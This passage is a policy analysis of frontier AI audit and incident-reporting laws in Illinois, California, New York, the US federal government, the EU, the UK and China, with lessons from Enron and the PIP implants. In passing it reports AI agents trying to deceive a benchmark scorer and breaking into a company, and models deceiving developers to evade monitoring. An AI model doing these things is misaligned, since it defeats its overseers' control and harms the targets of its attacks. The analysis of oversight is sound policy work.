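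The frameworks only have to address catastrophic risk. In Illinois, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A framework could therefore satisfy the law without addressing serious harm to a single user, such as a coding agent deleting the only copy of that user's passwords.

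The threshold is based on computing power rather than capability, so a very capable model could fall outside these laws if its developer trained it efficiently. Illinois counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

Lawyers disagree about New York's thresholds. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that New York covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power and sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 people. Latham & Watkins describe New York's thresholds as materially identical to those in the other two states. The higher figures match the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before amendments brought it closer to California's law, so Latham & Watkins' description is probably the current one.

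Each developer decides which tests to put in its framework and what result would count as dangerous. It must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but in California and New York this doesn't require it to have an audit. A developer could comply with that part of the law by truthfully writing that it seldom uses third parties.

### What the Illinois audit will cover

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. From 1 January 2028, every developer above the revenue threshold must hire a third party to perform an independent audit each year. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days before the requirement applies.

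The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law. The Act doesn't require the auditor to run new tests of the model. Suppose a developer's framework promises to ask every new model 200 questions about biological weapons and to have a safety committee review the answers before release. The auditor would check that staff asked the questions, that the committee met and that the published summary matches the results. The auditor wouldn't have to repeat the test or judge whether 200 questions were enough, so a competitor that promised only 20 easy questions could get an equally clean report.

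Two provisions could take the auditor further. The report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company has told the public that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, an auditor has good reason to examine the evidence for that claim. A cautious auditor might still only check that the evidence exists.

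The audit covers only one section of the Act. Latham & Watkins and Levi and colleagues both describe it as covering compliance with the whole Act, but the text refers to "the requirements of this Section". That section contains the rules on frameworks, reports on new models, honest statements and redactions. It also requires the developer to send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would learn something about how a company handles incidents, because the framework has to describe this, but wouldn't have to check whether the company reported each one on time.

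The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI auditors had none by September 2026. Unless someone writes them before 2028, two auditors could examine the same company to very different depths and both comply with the Act. Auditors must describe their methods and the information they reviewed, but the Act doesn't require them to state an assurance level.

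### The auditor's independence and access

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as the factories did in Gujarat. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act sets no limit on how many years an auditor can keep the same client, how much of its income may come from that client, or how soon its staff may take a job there. A developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year.

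The Illinois General Assembly also left "financial interest" undefined. The term clearly covers shares but may not cover business ties like Accenture's with Anthropic. A broad reading would better protect auditors' independence, but it would exclude several of the few firms large enough to do the work. Latham & Watkins expects the pool of auditors to be small in any case, because accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits.

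Auditors have a legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. This is a large improvement on contracts that let the developer refuse any request. But the Act doesn't mention access to the model, its weights or the company's staff. An auditor who wanted to run a model without its safeguards would have to argue that this was necessary to check compliance, and the developer could reply that the test records were enough.

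The developer can also make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or copying anything. Some of these limits are reasonable for files that describe how to steal a model's weights. If the developer applied them to every document, an auditor would find it hard to compare thousands of pages or let a colleague check the work.

The Act protects staff responsible for handling safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not list the auditor among those recipients. The Act also amends the state's general whistleblower law, but an employee would still be safer going to the attorney general before speaking to the auditor.

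### The report and the penalties

An auditor's report in Illinois must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- the assessment of internal controls
- the people who took part and any conflicts of interest they had
- the audit's methods and the information it relied on
- the lead auditor's signature.

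The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Under a similar rule, readers of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic would still have missed most of the best evidence. The Act also gives the state's emergency agency and attorney general only the redacted report. But it exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that lawmakers thought the two offices might obtain one.

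The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, publishes an inadequate document or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the Act. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with moderate assurance would cost at least $1 million, so the fine for skipping a first audit could be less than the price of such an audit. The damage to the company's reputation would probably cost it more than the fine.

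Under the Act, a critical audit report doesn't stop a release. From 2027, the Act does forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. But the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The fees divide the state's cost of running the scheme among the large developers. None of the money pays for auditors, although lawmakers could fund them the same way.

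### Reporting incidents

The three states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The EU's code for general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines according to the kind of harm.

| Jurisdiction | Usual deadline | More urgent cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk |
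| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk |
| EU code of practice | 15 days for serious harm to health or property | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly has longer to report.

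The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 could go unreported. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so three of the four kinds of incident in the Illinois definition would not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

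OpenAI's agents had tried to deceive the scorer they expected. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. But OpenAI could argue that agents trying to cheat on a benchmark didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. A regulator could reply that 700 agents attacking a real company did make one materially more likely. The regulator would have the better argument, but the developer decides first whether the definition is met. California's definition is almost the same and was already in force at the time.

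Illinois will also let members of the public report incidents, including those a developer has not disclosed. The reports will be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. From 2029, the state will publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about them.

### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI. Neither requires a developer to hire them.

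SB 813 creates a voluntary system for recognising IVOs. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognition and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

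Earlier drafts would have given participating developers more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records a version in which a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the party suing over harm from its model showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

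Dropping the presumption was sensible. It would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person would have borne the loss from any mistake. But without it, developers have little reason to use an IVO beyond reassuring customers and perhaps insurers. Lawmakers also removed the drafts' proposal for a new state commission on AI safety.

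The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. To register, an auditor must describe its services, list its certifications and explain which standards it applies. The state doesn't test auditors' competence, and the register must include a statement that a listing is not an endorsement. IVO status will therefore be the better sign of competence, if the agency sets demanding criteria.

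AB 1405's rules for audit reports are better than Illinois's in one respect. The auditor must describe anything within the audit's scope that it didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. But the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The three laws also treat conflicts of interest differently:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
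| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must follow it | Auditors of large frontier developers | Auditors that want IVO status | Anyone auditing compliance with California law |
| Payment by the client | Allowed if it doesn't depend on the result | Allowed at market rates if it doesn't depend on the result | Reasonable payment allowed |
| Other financial ties | Neither side may have an interest in the other | The auditor must identify and manage conflicts | No interest likely to impair independence |
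| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | No specific rule | Forbidden |
| Changing jobs | No specific rule | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit, and a 12-month wait for former employees who worked on its subject |

An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client, but the final law has no waiting period. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from most of these requirements, which should help large accounting firms enter the market.

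California is regulating AI auditors, but it does not yet have a law that requires an audit of a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that regulating auditors was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction, but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments.

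Virginia and Massachusetts are further behind and have not yet imposed a new audit requirement on frontier developers. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. In Massachusetts, a Senate-backed provision needs a deal by 5 January 2027 to become law.

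### The voluntary federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It tells federal agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that this access comes before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

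Thirty days would be longer than many outside evaluators have had, but a developer can offer less time or none. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", but the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or approval. The government therefore can't use the order to block a release, even if the model does badly in the government's tests. The benchmark also focuses on cyberattacks, so a model that deceives its users could do well in the review.

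Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for these reviews. A few days after that deadline, Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Only a handful of companies had been present when officials discussed it. Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights worried that the rules would favour their largest competitors.

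In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train its model on them and an attacker could learn from them. But those risks don't justify hiding who takes part or what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever changed a release.

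The order built on earlier agreements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads that work.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies with frontier models should set up:

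1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

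The accord's third layer improves on the Illinois audit because the auditor should find out whether a company's monitor catches dangerous behaviour. An auditor in Illinois could confirm that the company followed its written monitoring policy even if the monitor missed most of that behaviour. Under the fourth layer, the findings go to directors who could, in principle, delay a launch.

But the accord is two pages long and creates no new legal requirements. The published account of its terms mentions no minimum access for the auditor, no deadline and no duty to publish anything. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI's embedded assessments, which it presented as fulfilling the accord,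 show how freely a company can interpret its promise.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Congress has not yet done so. The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal and does not bind developers.

A federal law could replace much of the state system. Illinois will let developers follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules include requirements for incident reports and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315. Nothing public about the voluntary review suggests it would qualify. Congress could also override the state laws without replacing them with anything as strict. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

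### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

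The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories to the code agree to test any model with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators, whom they choose, test it too. The code allows two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable because there are so few evaluators, but it lets developers benefit from the shortage.

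After release, signatories must keep monitoring the model and give outside evaluators suitable free access to it. Signatories send their full risk reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and require access to a model to evaluate it, either directly or through independent experts it appoints. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no American state can do under the laws described here. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million, about a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

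The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents.

The investigations could depend on the law's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market, which some lawyers argue covers the companies' internal tests. The argument is serious because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. If it succeeds, the EU's strongest powers will apply only after the stage at which some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened, though the EU could still investigate the companies' released models.

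The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers can do this assessment themselves for most uses outside regulated products. An outside organization, called a notified body, must assess some biometric systems if the provider hasn't fully applied the relevant European standards. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to those products.

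These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards weren't ready. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So a European job applicant can't yet rely on the assessment having been completed.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has one of the most capable government testers, the AI Security Institute, but no law requires developers to submit their models to it. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, with independent checks and disclosure of incidents. He has indicated that the agreement should come before a dedicated British AI law.

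Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical document, providers are to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Providers can run the tests themselves. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and privacy, so passing is weak evidence about whether an agent would exceed its authority or deceive its developer. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life.

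### How the jurisdictions compare

The table includes laws that are not yet in effect, with the dates they take effect. "Own framework" means the developer must do whatever its published safety policy promises.

| Jurisdiction | Pre-release test | Independent auditor | Guaranteed access | Ongoing testing | Publication | Power to stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Own framework | Not required; auditors must register from 2029 | No | Own framework | Framework and reports on new models | No |
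| New York, from 2027 | Own framework | Not required | No | Own framework | Framework and reports on new models | No |
| Illinois, from 2027 and 2028 | Own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Materials needed to check compliance | Yearly audit of compliance, with no duty to retest the model | Redacted audit report, framework and reports on new models | No |
| US federal government | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Promised in the accord | No | Promised in the accord | No; the review framework is unpublished | No |
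| European Union | Required for models with systemic risk | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | The Commission can demand it | Required for models with systemic risk | Summaries where necessary | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Government institute, by agreement | No | Voluntary | Some government results | No |
| China | Required for many public services | Not required; the provider can test itself | The authorities can inspect | Continuing duties on content | List of registered services | Yes, for services that must register |

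## Who could run the audits and supervise the auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor, but its law creates no body to license auditors or inspect their work. The White House accord has a similar gap. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, it doesn't define who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

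### Five separate jobs

A full system of audits involves five jobs. For a coding agent that has to stay within its user's authority, they might look like this:

| Job | What somebody has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Set the standard | Decide that an agent fails if it exceeds its authority in more than 1% of tasks |
| Test | Run 1,000 scenarios and read the suspicious transcripts |
| Accredit auditors | Decide which organisations are competent and independent enough to run the test |
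| Inspect audits | Rerun some of the scenarios to check that the auditor reported them accurately |
| Enforce | Fine the developer or stop the release if the agent fails |

An organisation that does several of these jobs can hide its own mistakes. If the body that chose the 1% limit also runs the test, it can reinterpret the limit when the result is awkward. An accreditor that also sells audits has a reason to keep competitors out.

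In the federal review of AI models under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch an error. The framework's secrecy makes the problem worse. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a bill from Senator Warner that would make the NSA's review compulsory, with penalties. If the bill passed, a mistake by the NSA would do more damage.

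The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't rely on developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting pressure from their sponsor.

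### Four ways to divide the work

Governments could divide the five jobs in many ways, but most proposals resemble one of four designs.

| | Government tests models itself | Government licenses private auditors | Companies hire auditors, and a public body inspects them | Insurers or buyers demand audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal power | Strong if the law lets the agency demand access and stop a release | Strong if a developer can't operate without a licensed auditor | Strong over auditors; someone else must act against developers | Weak; they can only refuse to insure or buy |
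| Expertise | Public salaries make hiring hard | Auditors can pay market salaries | Auditors can pay market salaries, but the inspector needs experts too | Good on familiar losses, poor on new dangers |
| Speed | Slow to expand | Auditors can change methods quickly | Faults in an audit may emerge only after release | Quick to write into a contract |
| Secrecy | Can use classified evidence but may publish little | Depends on the licence | The inspector can read what the public can't | Results may stay with the insurer or buyer |
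| Main route to capture | Political pressure | Auditors compete to please developers | Inspectors may want jobs at audit firms | Buyers may want the product more than the truth |

A government agency doesn't have to win clients, and it can test for weapons risks using information that no private firm should hold. But it can still lose its independence to politicians. The US agency that tests frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI. A letter from Senator Budd's office (June 2026) cited reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two anonymous former officials said that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The government hired and fired one director within days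 in April, and the next resigned within months, leaving the center without a permanent director.

Being closer to the president may bring the center more prominence and money, as supporters of the new reporting line argue. But a tester that answers informally to politicians and publishes nothing can't give the public much assurance. A clear legal mandate would help. A House committee approved a bill in June to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

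*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes the second design most fully. The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government takes away the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcome.

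Suppose the government requires self-driving cars to stay below a maximum accident rate. One regulator might inspect software while another relies on sensors in the cars, and after a year the government could compare crashes among the companies each one oversees. This works because crashes are common enough to count. The government couldn't compare regulators of frontier AI by counting catastrophes, so it would have to judge their methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them. Letting companies choose their regulator also brings back the incentive to find a lenient one.

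A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 describes a similar federal proposal, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO with access to staff and unredacted records. Twice a year, the IVO would assess whether the developer had followed the law and whether its safety practices were adequate. This audit would be much stronger than the one Illinois will require. But a single federal center would write voluntary standards, test models, license the IVOs and review their results, leaving only enforcement to others. The center would have little reason to credit an IVO for finding a danger that the center's own tests had missed.

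The third design keeps the auditors private but puts a public inspector above them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body whose standards would need government approval. It could accredit auditors, fine them and revoke their accreditation. Its best way to check an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. To prevent capture, the body would have varied sources of funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls the body.

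Such a body needs to inspect often, because a fine deters an auditor only if:

fine > money saved by cutting corners / chance of getting caught

Suppose an auditor saves $400,000 by skipping tests. If the inspector repeats one audit in five and notices the missing work half the time, the chance of getting caught is 10%, so the fine has to exceed $4 million to outweigh the savings. That could bankrupt a small non-profit, so the inspector might hesitate to impose it. If the inspector checks part of every audit and notices the missing work 80% of the time, a fine just over $500,000 is enough. There are few frontier developers, so checking every audit is realistic.

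Insurers and buyers can demand audits without waiting for a new law. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and the AI company AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence, and require their frontier AI suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. But a developer that sells nothing has no customers to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which may not prioritise releasing products at all. This design can therefore usefully supplement the others but can't replace them.

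### The people and money available

None of the designs will work without enough experts, and public bodies have very different resources from one another and from the private sector.

| Organisation | Staff | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million a year, going by ABC News' comparison with the US |
| CAISSI, United States | No reliable public figure | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan |
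| METR | Between 21 and 50 employees as of January 2026 | About $71 million in commitments, raised in the six months to August 2026 |
| Accenture's work on AI evaluation | Not announced | At least $1 billion planned over five years |

The METR figure covers pledges rather than a yearly budget. Accenture's figure is planned spending, but it averages $200 million a year, about 20 times CAISSI's annual allocation.

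IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that each technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people if the center spent nothing on computing. IFP estimates that a basic version of the center would need $26 million a year, and one able to do everything in the government's AI plan would need $84 million. In June 2026, the center's parent agency, NIST, presented a request to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million (NIST 2026). That would cover the basic version, but Congress had not approved the request at that point.

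The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit serious expertise. It did this partly by hiring from the industry it tests. According to the institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People with that background know where to look for problems, but a public tester that relies on them also needs rules about when they can return to the industry.

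### What changed after Enron

Accountants have already tried supervising themselves. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work that year. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

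Before the Enron scandal, the large audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable review at about the time Enron failed. In 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors of listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and punishes violations. It inspects the largest firms every year. The PCAOB is a private non-profit, so it can pay more than a government agency, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Listed companies provide most of its money through compulsory fees.

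The PCAOB does several of the five jobs, but it doesn't audit companies itself, and another body can overrule it. Those two limits matter more than giving every job to a different organisation.

Public inspection appears to have improved audits. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The study wasn't randomised, but its finding fits the result from Gujarat, where auditors became more truthful when somebody checked their readings.

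PCAOB inspectors still found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after hiring PCAOB staff and obtaining confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. An inspection body for AI would need strict rules about staff leaving for the firms they inspect, and should choose its samples as late as possible.

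Andersen's collapse also left only four very large accounting firms. A regulator that closed one of them would leave many companies without an auditor, and the firms know it. Frontier AI has even fewer capable evaluators, so an inspector should be able to suspend one team or forbid one kind of work without shutting down the whole organisation.

### A certificate for dangerous implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. European law required a notified body to approve the company's quality system. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a large, government-authorised German testing firm, as its notified body.

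According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder admitted telling staff to hide evidence of the unapproved silicone from the inspectors. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

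The court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, although it had to act on evidence of a problem. An auditor could therefore meet the normal requirements and still certify a fraud. EU law now requires an unannounced visit to makers of such devices at least once every five years.

An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by showing the auditor a well-behaved model and its safety procedures while staff use a different model that the auditor has never heard of. Compute records can expose an undeclared training run, just as PIP's purchase records could have shown that it wasn't buying enough approved silicone for the implants it sold.

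*AI Gatekeepers* (2026), a paper about organisations that vouch for AI systems, recommends accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for notified bodies. These are a reasonable starting point, but TÜV Rheinland already had official authorisation when it certified PIP. Accreditation has to come with surprise checks and the right to examine records the company didn't choose to show.

### New York's missing audits

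A law that requires audits may produce very few. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law doesn't set a ratio that counts as failure, so an employer with terrible results can publish them and keep using the tool.

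For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer can say that its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than any other factor, and outsiders can't check whether that's true.

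The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller published a review of the department responsible. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in about two years. Job applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, so they have no reason to complain.

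Frontier AI audits could fail in the same way if developers decide whether the rules apply to a model that only their own staff use. Illinois avoids part of this problem because its audit requirement depends on a developer's revenue and the computing power it used in training, which are easier to check than a hiring tool's influence. The comptroller's review also supports having a different body conduct a second inspection, since the first agency had looked at the same companies and missed most of the possible violations.

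### Liability after a favourable audit

Some developers and policymakers want a favourable audit to protect companies in court. They argue that a developer can do everything experts recommend and still lose a lawsuit after an unforeseeable accident. Legal protection would reward careful companies and give others a reason to accept voluntary audits.

Presuming that the developer of an audited system took reasonable care puts the people the system harms at a disadvantage. Suppose an audited agent deletes a hospital's records. The hospital would have to prove that the developer did not take reasonable care, and most of the evidence is inside the company. California dropped such a presumption from SB 813, so its courts can give a thorough audit a lot of weight and a shallow one very little. Leaving that judgment to the courts is better while audit standards are so immature.

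Brundage and colleagues take no firm position on liability shields but think the case for them is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a system in a way that even the best safeguards couldn't plausibly have prevented. They warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people.

An auditor with a few dozen employees could face liability claims far larger than its fee, and might sensibly refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. A developer could also sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. But complete immunity from lawsuits would remove one of the auditor's reasons to be careful. After years of litigation over the PIP implants, a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The ruling gave victims a chance of compensation from a company that still had money.

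*AI Gatekeepers* rejects simply copying strict liability from financial markets, under which an auditor could have to pay even if it had not been careless. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors the same kind of conditional safe harbour they propose for outside researchers. A sensible version would bar developers from suing over honest findings but still let injured people sue an auditor for negligence, with damages capped at an amount the auditor could insure.

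### The risk of false comfort

Enron's investors and PIP's patients might have been more cautious if no auditor had approved the companies. AI audits could mislead people in the same way, especially if customers take a narrow finding as approval of the whole system. CDT warns that a badly designed assessment regime could overlook the harms that affect people most and do more to protect AI companies than the public.

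Defenders of audits reply that people will trust or distrust AI systems anyway, and that developers' own statements are an even weaker basis for that judgment. Desai proposes that reports state their scope, limits and main findings. *AI Gatekeepers* suggests a short certificate or score for each system, and general information about the testing methods. A certificate or score is easier to use than a full report but also easier to misread, so it should at least come with the product version and the largest risk that the auditor didn't examine.

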